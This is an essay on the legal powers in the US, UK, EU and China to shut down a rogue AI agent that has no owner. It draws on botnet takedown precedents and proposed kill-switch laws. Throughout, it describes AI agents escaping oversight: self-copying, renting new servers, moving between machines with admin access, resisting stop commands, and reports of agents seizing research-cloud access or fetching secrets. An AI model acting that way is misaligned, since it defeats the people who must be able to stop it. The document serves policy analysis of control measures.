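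The government has jurisdiction over any American owners of machines on the decentralised market, but it still has to identify them. If there is a company behind the market's software, the government could order it to help.

### Whether these powers are enough

Part of the case for relying on existing law comes from Dodge, who points out that Congress deliberately added cyber systems to the DPA's definition of critical infrastructure in 2003, and that Presidents have long used the Act for advanced computing. A government lawyer could add that Congress wrote emergency laws in broad terms because it couldn't predict every emergency. IEEPA's power to prohibit transactions is broad, and a company that received a plausible order while a hospital was in trouble would probably obey first and sue later. Anthropic obeyed the export order in June, despite doubts about whether the law allowed it.

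Elizabeth Goitein, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, noted in *The Atlantic* in 2019 that some officials had interpreted section 706 to cover the internet. She warned that the section could then serve as a national "kill switch" as soon as a President proclaimed a threat of war. Her concern about misuse might also lead a judge to resist a broad reading, because a reading that lets a President disconnect a rogue agent would also let a President disconnect a newspaper that criticizes the government.

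Grabow (2026) makes a similar complaint in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argues that Presidents of both parties have kept expanding the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the administration was spending DPA money on a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Stopping an AI agent that attacks hospitals is closer to defence than building a pipeline, but the wide discretion Congress gave the President to finance production doesn't imply similar discretion to order services to stop.

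The Carnegie Endowment's *Government Intervention in Extremis* found no precedent for a government taking over a cloud service, and no agreement on what should trigger or end a takeover. Officials who improvise one without knowing the provider's systems could make an outage longer. This is a good reason for the government to have the provider's own engineers carry out any order, and to practise with them beforehand, whichever law it uses.

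Goitein and Grabow are more persuasive about a purely domestic agent. Existing powers are probably enough when a US company is willing to help, when a foreigner is clearly involved or when the agent attacks federal computers or the grid. But these powers leave a gap when an agent with no foreign link runs on the servers of a US company that won't cooperate. Congress could close this gap with a short law that let an official order a compute provider to suspend a specific account for a few days, subject to prompt review by a judge. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't do this, because its emergency orders don't apply to companies that only rent out machines.

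## Powers over data centres and networks in the United Kingdom, the European Union and China

In 2026 a group of British MPs proposed giving the government the power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. The order would have gone to the company running the data centre, so the government would not have needed to find the AI system's operator. The House of Commons did not adopt the proposal, and the government later rejected the idea. Britain, the European Union and China have other powers over computing and networks, but lawmakers designed most of them for disasters, unsafe products or public disorder.

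### The power in new clause 12

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed the power as new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update Britain's rules on protecting essential services from cyberattacks. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also backed the proposal.

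UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State a power to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre". The power would not have existed until ministers made those regulations.

Before giving a direction, the Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of a relevant computer system or network, and that this posed a *catastrophic risk*. That meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. An attack on one hospital's booking system would probably not have qualified, but an attack on dozens of hospitals might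 have. The power would have applied whether the AI system was acting autonomously or under someone's direction, so officials wouldn't have had to work out which before acting.

The regulations would have had to make data centres that train or run AI install the equipment needed for a shutdown. Data centres would also have had to have a secure line to the Secretary of State and hold regular emergency exercises. The American AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require such exercises. After a shutdown, a data centre would have had to report what went wrong and take steps to prevent a repeat before it reopened.

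Sobel's clause also went further than the American bill because it would have let officials turn systems off themselves. They could have closed premises or taken "any other action necessary" to control the risk, but only if the Secretary of State believed that the data centre's operator had broken the rules on equipment, communications, exercises or reopening, or might be about to. Breaking those rules would have been an offence, but the clause didn't expressly make it an offence to disobey a shutdown direction. This seems to be an oversight, which the regulations could probably have corrected.

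The Secretary of State would have had to report any direction to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. If officials had acted directly, they would have had to give the company written reasons as soon as practicable and tell it that it could apply to the High Court. The court could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements, or ordered compensation. The clause provided for notice only after officials had acted, although Computer Weekly described it as advance notice of a shutdown. Acting first makes sense in an emergency, but a company that won its case would already have been offline.

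### Whether it covered an agent with no users

The clause counted an AI system as "used or deployed" only if it was available to a substantial number of individuals in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. An ownerless agent might have no users and so not meet this condition. The definition of an emergency included the same condition, so the Secretary of State couldn't have avoided the problem by closing the whole data centre instead.

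Suppose Pellwick's agent rented a server near London and used it to attack hospitals across Britain. The agent sells its reports to businesses, so it probably isn't available to a substantial number of individuals. If a British water company had bought a report, the government could argue that the agent was available to an essential service. That argument would be harder to make about the hospitals, since they never asked for the agent's services. The government might also argue that the relevant AI system was the underlying model, which could have millions of British users through other products. But only the agent would be using the copy on the server, and a court might treat that copy as a separate system.

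Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a revised version in August. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), an emergency could arise from any AI system "operating from data centres", which would include an agent with no users, but the power to shut down an AI system without closing its data centre still applied only to systems "deployed on a substantial scale". Read literally, the amendment would have let the Secretary of State close an entire data centre to stop Pellwick's agent but not order the shutdown of the agent alone. A court would probably have accepted that a power to close the building included a power to close part of it, but Parliament could have avoided the question by extending the shutdown power to any AI system that caused the emergency.

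The revised version extended the duties to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale and set a maximum prison sentence of two years for breaching those duties. It also contained numbering errors that attached the High Court safeguards to the wrong subsections.

Neither version would have helped much with the strangers' computers on the decentralised market. The bill regulates data centres with a computing capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for its own needs, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. A spare computer in someone's home uses a tiny fraction of that. The government would, however, know whom to contact at the larger sites. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan explains that operators would have to give regulators details such as their names and addresses.

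### Why the government rejected it

MPs considered Sobel's new clause 12 on 16 June 2026, in a single debate on about twenty new clauses and many smaller amendments. The other proposals ranged from election security to the food supply, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The House voted on only three amendments, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). One, which called for a strategy to reduce dependence on foreign technology, lost by 255 votes to 77. The Commons finished with the bill that day without adding the clause, and the bill reached the Lords on 17 June.

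In the Lords, Clement-Jones argued that the government "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown". The government responded on 11 September that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the United Kingdom wouldn't stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported a similar objection, that a British switch would not defend against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

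A power over British data centres could be useful even though Britain probably couldn't control AI worldwide. If an agent is attacking hospitals from a server near London, stopping the server helps even if the agent's model remains available abroad. Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, made roughly this argument when he said that Britain isn't truly sovereign over AI if it can't "pull the plug" on threats on its own soil.

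In response to the summer's incidents, the government changed the bill in a different way. On 12 October it said it would look at strengthening the bill against AI risks. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) adds that the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI were working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. A week after that announcement, the government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the new powers as a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world.

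The new clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller, in *Cyber security*, notes that when an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller also objects that organisations wouldn't have to report near misses. His own company found one of its agents trying to fetch secrets from its live systems, but its defences stopped the attempt, so there was no incident to report. The company sells AI security, which gives him a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the warning signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack support his objection.

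The bill could still help officials find out about an ownerless agent sooner. Regulated organisations would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours of learning of it and give a fuller account within 72 hours, even if it hadn't yet disrupted their services. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November and that the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, so it was not yet law.

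Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since called for an international agreement that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Sobel's clause would have given ministers one way to step in, but the government has not proposed a shutdown power of its own.

### Britain's other powers

Part 4 of the same bill might achieve much of the same result. It would let the Secretary of State direct regulated organisations, including data centres and cloud companies, to take steps needed to protect national security. When the government introduced the bill in 2025, it gave isolating high-risk systems as an example. The power would seem to cover directing a cloud company to isolate one customer's machines, whether or not the customer's AI agent had any users.

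A Part 4 direction would have to address a risk to national security, which one agent sending false bills probably wouldn't pose. Unlike Sobel's clause, the bill wouldn't require data centres to install shutdown equipment or hold exercises for such directions. Parliament might not see every direction. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a minister first agreed that Parliament would have some way to scrutinise even redacted directions. He later wrote that the default was to lay copies before Parliament, with an exception for national security.

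The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gives ministers a much broader power. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, the government can make temporary regulations without waiting for Parliament. Threats to human welfare include loss of life and disruption to health services, energy supplies or communications. The regulations can prohibit activities and allow officials to confiscate or destroy property, so ministers could use them to order a cloud company to close an account or to let officials seize the machine running an AI system.

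The government can use this Act only if the need is urgent and existing laws might be too slow or too weak. Each measure must be proportionate. The regulations lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days of receiving them. Approved regulations last no more than 30 days, though the government can make new ones. Ministers have been reluctant to use these powers and did not use them during the COVID-19 pandemic.

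No British statute clearly provides for an AI shutdown, as Clement-Jones said. But the Civil Contingencies Act probably gives the government enough authority to halt an agent that is attacking hospitals nationwide. The Act's main weakness is that officials would have to write the regulations during the attack and send them to companies that might never have practised a shutdown. Sobel's clause would have improved preparation more than it extended legal authority.

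Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 is narrower. It lets the Secretary of State require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a communications network or service, if he or she reasonably believes this is necessary for public safety, public health or national security. Such an order could stop an internet provider from connecting a data centre. The power fits cloud computing less well, because cloud companies mainly run programs rather than carry signals, which is the main function of a communications service. The restriction can cover particular services, so the provider might not have to disconnect all its customers. The agent would keep running on the isolated machine, but it couldn't attack anyone over that connection.

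### The European Union's power over websites and apps

The EU AI Act's withdrawal powers apply to the companies responsible for a model or system. The Act also brings AI systems under a general product safety law, Regulation 2019/1020, which lets authorities involve companies that aren't responsible for the product. Under Article 14 of that regulation, an authority that has no other effective way to eliminate a serious risk can require content about a dangerous product to be removed from an online interface, such as a website or app, or require a warning to be shown there. If nobody complies, the authority can order online service providers to restrict access to the interface, and can ask other companies to help.

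Because this procedure allows for a seller who ignores the authorities, it might work against an agent with no operator. An internet provider could block the website where Pellwick's agent sells its reports, for example, if the website counts as an online interface. The regulation defines an online interface as software that a business runs, or that someone runs on its behalf, to give customers access to its products. Pellwick has dissolved, so it is doubtful that anyone runs the website on its behalf. The authority might reply that the definition should cover a website that a business set up and never closed, which would suit the law's purpose but is a loose reading of its wording.

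Even if the authority won that argument, it could only stop customers from reaching the agent. Blocking the sales website would reduce the agent's income, as would a ban on buying the reports, but its attacks on hospitals would continue because they don't pass through the site. If the host shut down the whole server to comply, that copy of the agent would stop, but the regulation doesn't clearly require this.

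The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, may be more useful. It requires member states to let their authorities give binding instructions to essential organisations, including on measures needed to prevent or remedy an incident. Large cloud and data centre companies count as essential, so an authority could try to instruct a cloud company to close the agent's account. The company might object that its service is working normally and that the incident is at the hospital. The authority could certainly instruct a hospital covered by the directive to block the agent's traffic.

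A cloud or data centre company normally answers to the authority in the EU country where it has its main establishment. If that country is Ireland, a French authority dealing with attacks on French hospitals would usually have to ask its Irish counterpart to act.

### China's powers over networks

Article 58 of China's Cybersecurity Law, as numbered when the law took effect in 2017, lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area when they need to protect national security and public order or deal with a major public security incident. The State Council, China's central government, must decide on the measure or approve it. The law does not require a court's approval or set a maximum length, although it describes the measures as temporary.

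Before this law existed, Chinese authorities blocked most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after deadly riots there in July 2009. A similar order would isolate any agent running in the region, but copies elsewhere would keep running. It would also cut off internet access for businesses, hospitals and emergency services.

A less drastic provision of the same law is better suited to an agent with no owner. When a cybersecurity incident occurs, the authorities must require network operators to take technical and other necessary measures to remove the danger and stop the harm from spreading. Network operators include the owners and managers of networks and companies that provide network services, so officials could order the cloud company hosting an agent to act without knowing who launched it.

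In September 2025 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which treats loss of human control as a risk and makes preventing it one of the principles of AI governance. The framework is guidance and gives officials no new power to shut anything down. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI, but it refers only in general terms to monitoring risks and strengthening supervision. In an emergency, officials would therefore rely on their general powers over networks.

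| Power | Status | Trigger | Who would have to act | Smallest thing it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New clause 12 (UK) | Not adopted | AI-related compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | Data centre operators; officials if operators broke the rules | One AI system, if it had enough British users |
| Part 4 directions (UK) | Bill, not yet law | Risk to national security | Regulated organisations, including cloud companies | Probably one customer's machines |
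| Civil Contingencies Act (UK) | In force | Urgent threat of serious damage | Anyone the regulations name | One account or machine |
| Section 132 (UK) | In force | Threat to public safety, public health or national security | Communications companies, on Ofcom's direction | One network or service |
| Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14 (EU) | In force | Serious risk with no other effective remedy | Online service providers | Access to one website or app |
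| NIS2 instructions (EU) | In force, through national laws | Need to prevent or remedy an incident | Essential organisations, including large cloud companies | Possibly one account |
| Regional restrictions (China) | In force | Threat to national security or public order, or a major incident | Network companies in the area | Communications in one area |
| Incident measures (China) | In force | Cybersecurity incident | Network operators | One account or machine |

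### Closing a data centre or stopping one customer

Shutting down a data centre to stop an agent could also cut off hundreds of organisations that have nothing to do with the agent. In September 2025, more than 600 public systems went offline after a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea. The flames directly reached fewer than a hundred of them, and staff shut down most of the rest to protect them from the heat. Many of the systems took weeks to restore. An orderly shutdown would do less physical damage than a fire, but users would lose the same services while it lasted.

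The effects can also spread beyond the data centre's direct customers. Mondaq points out that many data centres serve banks and large cloud companies whose own systems are interconnected. In Britain, Amazon and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, according to competition authority figures that the MP Chi Onwurah cited in the June debate. This concentration makes it easier for officials to contact the companies that host most cloud customers, but it also means closing one of those companies' sites could disrupt many services at once.

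Suppose an agent does £1 million of damage an hour from a data centre whose other customers would lose £10 million for each hour it was closed. Closing the data centre for six hours would cost those customers £60 million, so it would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least 60 hours of damage by the agent. If engineers could find and stop the agent's machine within six hours, the agent would do at most £6 million of damage and the other customers would lose nothing. These figures are invented, but they show why a short delay to find the right machine can be better than immediate closure. The calculation changes if the agent is about to cause deaths, or if it copies itself to new machines while the engineers search.

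How precisely a company can act depends on the service it provides. A cloud company controls the software that divides its machines among customers, so it can usually suspend one account. Many data centres only rent out space, electricity and cooling to customers who bring their own equipment. The operator may not know what its customers' machines are running, but it can cut the power to one rack. If the rack belongs to a cloud company, cutting the power would also cut off any other customers using those machines, so officials would do better to order the cloud company to suspend the account.

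Sobel's clause didn't require the Secretary of State to try the narrower option first. Human rights law, which protects property, would probably have required a proportionate response anyway, but an explicit rule would have been clearer to the official making the decision. The regulations could have told officials to shut down the account first, then the machine, then the rack, and to close the whole site only if those steps failed or would take too long.

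Closing the whole site would be easiest to justify if nobody could tell which machines the agent was using. An agent with administrator access to the data centre's management software, like the access OpenAI's agents gained to part of the company's research cloud, could move between machines or restore an account as soon as staff suspended it. Cutting power to the whole site would stop the agent there if staff could remove its files and accounts before they switched everything back on.

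Pellwick's agent would survive even the closure of a data centre, because its copies elsewhere would rent replacement capacity. Many of the data centre's other customers would have no backup system to switch to. The closure would therefore disrupt them more than it would disrupt the agent, unless the authorities could stop the other copies at about the same time.

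## Court orders that let officials disable software directly

US courts have sometimes let officials stop harmful software themselves when they couldn't make its operator stop it. Most of these cases involved a *botnet*, a network of infected computers that criminals direct through command servers. The usual response is a *takedown*, in which officials and companies together disable the servers, domain names or software. A government can use a takedown to halt a program on thousands of strangers' computers without finding the person who runs it. Takedowns are weaker precedents for an agent that nobody runs, because the courts' authority came from the crimes of the people behind the software.

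### The Coreflood case

The Coreflood malware recorded what people typed on infected computers, including bank passwords, so that its operators could steal their money. The Department of Justice announced in April 2011 that Coreflood had infected more than two million computers in nearly a decade. Each infected computer regularly contacted a command server for instructions.

Seizing the criminals' servers would not have been enough to stop Coreflood, because the software kept running and collecting passwords when no server answered. The government therefore planned to replace the servers with its own and send the software a command to stop. The Register (2011) reported that no US law enforcement agency had asked a court for permission to do this before, although Dutch officials had done something similar a year earlier.

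The government did not know who ran Coreflood, so its lawyers sued 13 "John Does", the name American courts use for unidentified defendants, and accused them of wire fraud, bank fraud and illegal interception of communications. They relied on section 1345 of title 18 of the US Code, which lets the government ask a civil court to halt certain frauds without first convicting anyone. Section 2521 allows similar action against illegal interception.

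On 12 April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut granted a temporary restraining order after hearing only the government. On the same day officials used warrants to seize five command servers and 29 domain names. The Internet Systems Consortium, a non-profit organisation that maintains internet software, set up substitute servers using a copy of the Coreflood botnet's code. Its version could send only the stop command, according to Dark Reading's *Coreflood Botnet An Attractive Target For Takedown For Many Reasons*. Whenever an infected computer in the United States contacted a substitute server for instructions, the server sent the command to stop Coreflood. Coreflood started again each time the computer restarted, so the server had to keep sending the command.

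The plan exploited a weakness in Coreflood. Many newer botnets check that a command comes from their real operators, but Coreflood was too old to have that protection (Virus Bulletin, *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet*, 2011).

The US District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Preliminary Injunction* (2011) extended the arrangement on 25 April. Officials could send the stop command only to computers that they reasonably believed were in the United States. They could record the time and internet address of each contact, but could not keep anything else a computer sent. The injunction also required domain name companies to redirect Coreflood's traffic to the substitute server. Companies in Australia, Britain, Canada and Singapore had sold some of the names listed in the order, but the registries that kept the master records were all in Virginia, where an American court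 could easily enforce its orders.

The defendants still had a right to know about the case. The government emailed the court papers to their last known addresses, sent copies by courier except where it knew the address was false, and posted them online. None of the defendants responded, so the court could decide the case on the government's sworn evidence.

Contacts from infected computers fell by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad between 13 and 22 April, according to the Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). These figures are only a rough guide to the number of infected machines, because a computer made contact each time it restarted.

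Officials sent no stop commands abroad, so the large fall there must have had other causes. The government credited antivirus companies, which caught up once Coreflood could no longer update itself, and owners who cleaned their computers after hearing about the infection. The stop command mainly limited the damage in the meantime. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers, but the software had already stopped, so hospital staff could concentrate on repairs.

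The FBI deleted Coreflood only from computers whose owners agreed in writing. It sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 organisations and other victims, none of whom reported any harm, according to Krebs on Security (2011). In June it proposed to switch off the substitute server, although Coreflood would then start running again on the computers that were still infected. The FBI considered this acceptable because the criminals had lost the domain names they needed to collect stolen data. A restart would be a much greater risk with an AI agent, which could resume its attacks without anyone to direct it.

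### Warrants that apply across the country

Since Coreflood, the government has increasingly used search warrants instead of civil injunctions. Before December 2016, a federal magistrate judge could normally issue a warrant only for property in the judge's own district. A botnet could infect computers in all 94 federal districts, and the Justice Department argued that it couldn't coordinate 94 warrants at once (Congressional Research Service, *Disrupting Botnets*, 2024).

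The 2016 amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets one judge authorise remote searches of computers in other districts if someone has used technology to hide a computer's location, or if officials are investigating criminal hacking that has damaged computers in at least five districts. Officials can then copy or seize information on those computers. The Justice Department treats malware as a tool of crime and deleting it as a form of seizure.

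The judge must find *probable cause*, a fair probability that the information is connected with a crime and is in the place officials want to search. Officials normally have 14 days to carry out the warrant and must make reasonable efforts to tell the owner. A judge can let them delay that notice, usually for up to 30 days, if telling the owner at once might warn the hackers.

In early 2021, hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind *web shells*, small programs that would let them back in. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds remained on American servers at the end of March. On 13 April the FBI copied as many as it could, then removed them by sending each web shell a command that made the server delete it. The command used the exact file path to avoid deleting anything else. Afterwards the FBI tried to contact the owners, as IAPP's *FBI accessed computers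 to delete Microsoft Exchange hacks* (2021) reported.

The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* warned that, even after the operation, owners of those servers might still need to install Microsoft's security update and remove hackers who had got further into their networks. Removing one of an agent's tools from a victim's server would have similarly limited effects.

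PlugX was malware that hackers backed by the Chinese government had used for years. French authorities and the security company Sekoia.io helped the FBI find a way to make it delete itself. The FBI tested the commands and confirmed that they didn't affect a computer's other functions or collect its contents. The Department of Justice reported that the FBI used nine warrants between August 2024 and 3 January 2025 to remove PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. Internet providers passed on notices of the operation to the owners. The government didn't announce the operation until January 2025, according to The Record.

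In 2017 the FBI set out to disable Kelihos, a botnet whose infected computers passed instructions to one another, so seizing a central server would not have stopped it. The FBI joined the network and spread false routing information until the infected computers communicated only with an FBI server. The same technique might work against copies of an AI agent that coordinate directly. However, the FBI could predict how Kelihos would respond to the false information, whereas each copy of an agent might look for another way to reach the others.

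### Private suits and orders to third parties

Companies can obtain takedown orders too. In 2011 Microsoft won a restraining order against the Rustock botnet, and US marshals seized its command servers from data centres. iTnews' *Offensive action against botnets* notes that this order and the one against Coreflood both came from civil suits that the courts kept secret until after the raids. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an injunction to disrupt another botnet, Trickbot. The company relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking), intellectual property law and claims for other civil wrongs.

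A company needs a court order because fighting back against hackers can be illegal. ZwillGen's *Court Authorizes U.S. Gov’t to Kill Zombies* (2011) points out that a private party who tampers with software on someone else's computer without permission may be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A hospital can therefore block an agent from its own network but normally can't legally break into the server the agent is attacking from.

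Private suits can also go wrong. In 2014 Microsoft obtained a secret order over domain names belonging to No-IP, a company whose customers included people spreading malware. Microsoft meant to block only the malicious traffic, but a technical error also cut off legitimate users. No-IP said millions of people lost service. The judge had heard only from Microsoft, so No-IP had no chance to warn the court.

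Federal courts can order other companies to help under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that allows orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of" the courts' jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that gambling suspects dialled. The suspects were using the company's lines, the work was easy, and the FBI couldn't do it without the company.

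In 2016, the government persuaded a magistrate judge to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government withdrew its request after finding another way to unlock the phone. In a separate case, a judge in New York refused to make Apple unlock a drug dealer's phone, partly because Congress had considered requiring companies to give such help but had not done so.

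Suspending a cloud account is much closer to the telephone case. The agent is using the cloud company's machines, and the company can suspend the account with tools it already has. An order that made a model's developer write a program to track down escaped copies would be more like the demand to Apple.

The All Writs Act only helps a court carry out authority it already has, so there must first be a valid warrant or lawsuit. Congress can also limit this power by passing a law on the same subject, since the Supreme Court held in 1985 that courts must follow a specific statute where one applies.

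### Objections to altering other people's computers

Some security specialists worried in 2011 that the Coreflood operation might damage computers. Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that "you might blow up some important machine". eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently* reported that Paul Ducklin of the security company Sophos asked whether the criminals might have changed the stop command to erase the hard drive. Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher, replied in iTnews' *Coreflood takedown may lead to trouble* that the people behind the operation had tested it thoroughly.

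Warner's answer was convincing for Coreflood. FBI agent Neumiller (2011) told the court in *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* that the FBI had infected test computers and successfully run the uninstall command on them. Those tests were good evidence because a conventional program usually responds to a command the same way on similar machines. Similar tests of an AI agent would be less reassuring, since two copies with different memories may respond differently to the same message.

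The privacy objection is harder to answer with tests. Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, argues that these warrants stretch criminal law because their purpose is to repair innocent people's computers, and the hackers will almost certainly never stand trial. In one operation the Justice Department made public in January 2024, judges in Houston issued warrants that let the FBI delete malware from hundreds of home and office routers nationwide and wait up to 60 days to tell the owners. Under the same theory, a single judge who has heard only from prosecutors could approve deleting any code they consider a tool of crime.

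The ACLU, a civil liberties group, urged the rules committee to reject the whole amendment. The committee went ahead, but in its note to the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* it left the courts to decide whether such warrants satisfy the Fourth Amendment. That amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and requires a warrant to describe the place and the property precisely. The government argues that a warrant is precise enough if it identifies the malware and the kind of device infected, even if nobody knows who owns each device.

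Judges have only partly settled the legal basis for such orders. The Coreflood court found the stop command reasonable because it was minimally intrusive and served needs beyond ordinary law enforcement, including "community caretaking", which covers police work such as removing a hazard from a road. This reasoning could apply to an ownerless agent because it concerns protecting the public rather than catching a criminal. But nobody argued against the government in court, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held in *Caniglia v. Strom* that community caretaking doesn't by itself justify entering a home without a warrant. After that ruling, community caretaking is a less secure basis for altering computers in people's homes.

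Legal scholars disagree about whether the Fourth Amendment applies. Zeitlin (2015), in *Botnet Takedowns and the Fourth Amendment*, argues that the government could, without carrying out a search or seizure, do more to infected computers than it had done by then. Jonathan Mayer, in *Government Hacking* (2018), argues that government hacking is always a search. Mayer's view seems safer for officials to follow, since getting a warrant takes little time compared with preparing and testing a command.

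Edgar wants Congress to replace these warrants with a law specifically about removing malware. The law would let judges seek independent technical advice and require the government to report any mistakes to the court. His proposal would address much of the privacy objection, but it covers only devices that hackers have taken over from innocent owners, so it would not apply to an agent running on machines it rents.

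### Whether anyone is committing a crime

Section 1345 lets the government sue when "a person" is committing or about to commit one of the listed crimes, which are mostly frauds. An AI agent is not a legal person, and fraud requires intent to deceive. The botnet provision of Rule 41 has a similar limit because it applies only to investigations of a particular hacking crime, and that crime requires someone to act knowingly or intentionally.

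This may not matter in the first days of an attack. Officials often won't know whether an agent has a hidden operator, and they can get a warrant without naming a culprit. A judge might reasonably infer from repeated break-ins that somebody is behind them. But that inference weakens as investigators learn more, and if they prove that nobody controls the agent, they could undermine the government's authority to act.

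The government might then look for someone deliberately keeping the agent running. A host that ignored warnings might qualify, but prosecutors would probably have to show that it wanted the attacks to succeed, and most hosts only want to be paid for their services. Private plaintiffs face a similar problem, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue only someone who violated it.

An order is also harder to apply to other companies when there is no defendant. The Coreflood injunction bound the domain name companies by describing them as acting under the defendants' direction or control. Without a defendant, a court would need another basis for ordering such companies to act.

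The International Cybercrime Prevention Act, a bill from the 2021–2022 Congress that did not become law, would have extended the injunction power in section 1345 to hacking that damaged at least 100 computers in a year. Because it still required a hacking crime, it would not have solved the problem of ownerless agents. A law for those agents would have to apply based on what the software is doing, whether or not anyone intended it.

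### Software that may not accept a stop command

Coreflood's operators had built in a stop command, so the FBI only had to find it and send it. An AI agent may have a similar means of control, such as a server from which every copy fetches updates. If the agent accepts only updates signed with a digital key, officials would need that key, which may have disappeared with the company that made the agent.

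Officials could also send the agent a message telling every copy to shut down. Agents read emails and web pages, and attackers have often tricked them with instructions hidden there. The message might work on some copies, but others might ignore it or treat it as an attack. A judge asked to approve the message would have little way of knowing what else it might cause the agent to do.

The operators of a Chinese botnet of more than 200,000 devices tried to stop the FBI from disrupting it and failed, according to the Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*. The malware on each device relied on them to change tactics. An agent with its own model could respond on every machine at once, perhaps by changing its program or moving to a new host, so officials would have to prepare for several possible responses before sending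 their first command.

### Pellwick's agent

The copy on the US cloud is the easiest target. The hospital's booking system has gone offline twice, so investigators have good reason to suspect criminal hacking, and they can't immediately rule out that someone has taken over the agent. An ordinary warrant would let them copy the account's files, and a judge could use the All Writs Act to order the cloud company to suspend the account. Such an order would partly fill the gap in federal emergency powers over an uncooperative American company, but only while investigators can plausibly suspect a crime.

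The botnet provision of Rule 41 would cover computers the agent had broken into, if they were in at least five districts. The FBI could ask a court for permission to delete tools the agent had left there. The provision would not cover machines on the decentralised market, because their owners rented them out willingly and the agent hasn't damaged them.

Investigators could try to find those machines by setting up a fake company network and recording where the agent's probes came from. If the agent hid its location, they could use the other provision of Rule 41 to seek a warrant for software that reveals it. The FBI used this method before the rule was amended in 2016, when it took over a hidden website for child abuse images and identified its visitors. Several courts later found that the judge had lacked authority to issue that warrant, and the amendment was meant to give judges this authority.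 Once investigators had found the American machines, internet providers could ask the owners to unplug them, much as they contacted the owners of computers infected with Coreflood.

The Coreflood court limited its stop command to computers in the United States, and a judge would probably limit an order against Pellwick's agent in the same way. The copy on the foreign server would then keep running, and it could rent replacement servers while the FBI was still contacting owners.

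Investigators should therefore study the files from the US account before they shut down any copy. All the copies run the same program, so they may share an update channel or a flaw. If every copy checks a domain name for updates and accepts them without a key, officials could test a stop command on the captured copy, take over the domain through an American registry, and send the command to the other copies. If Pellwick built no such channel, officials would have to find and stop each copy separately.

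## Court proceedings against the thing itself and the abatement of dangers

A government that can't find anyone to sue can sometimes sue property instead. American courts regularly hear cases against ships, aircraft and sums of money, and they can decide those cases even if no owner appears. Officials can also destroy some dangerous things before a judge has ruled. These powers suit an AI agent with no operator better than orders to people do, but officials still have to get control of something the agent needs.

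### How a case against a thing works

Courts developed in rem proceedings largely to deal with ships. A ship can cause a collision in one port while its owner is in another country. The local court can *arrest* the ship, which means taking it into custody, and the owner can usually get it back by putting up money. If nobody appears, the court can sell the ship to pay the claimants, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* explains. The buyer's title is good against everyone, including people who took no part in the case.

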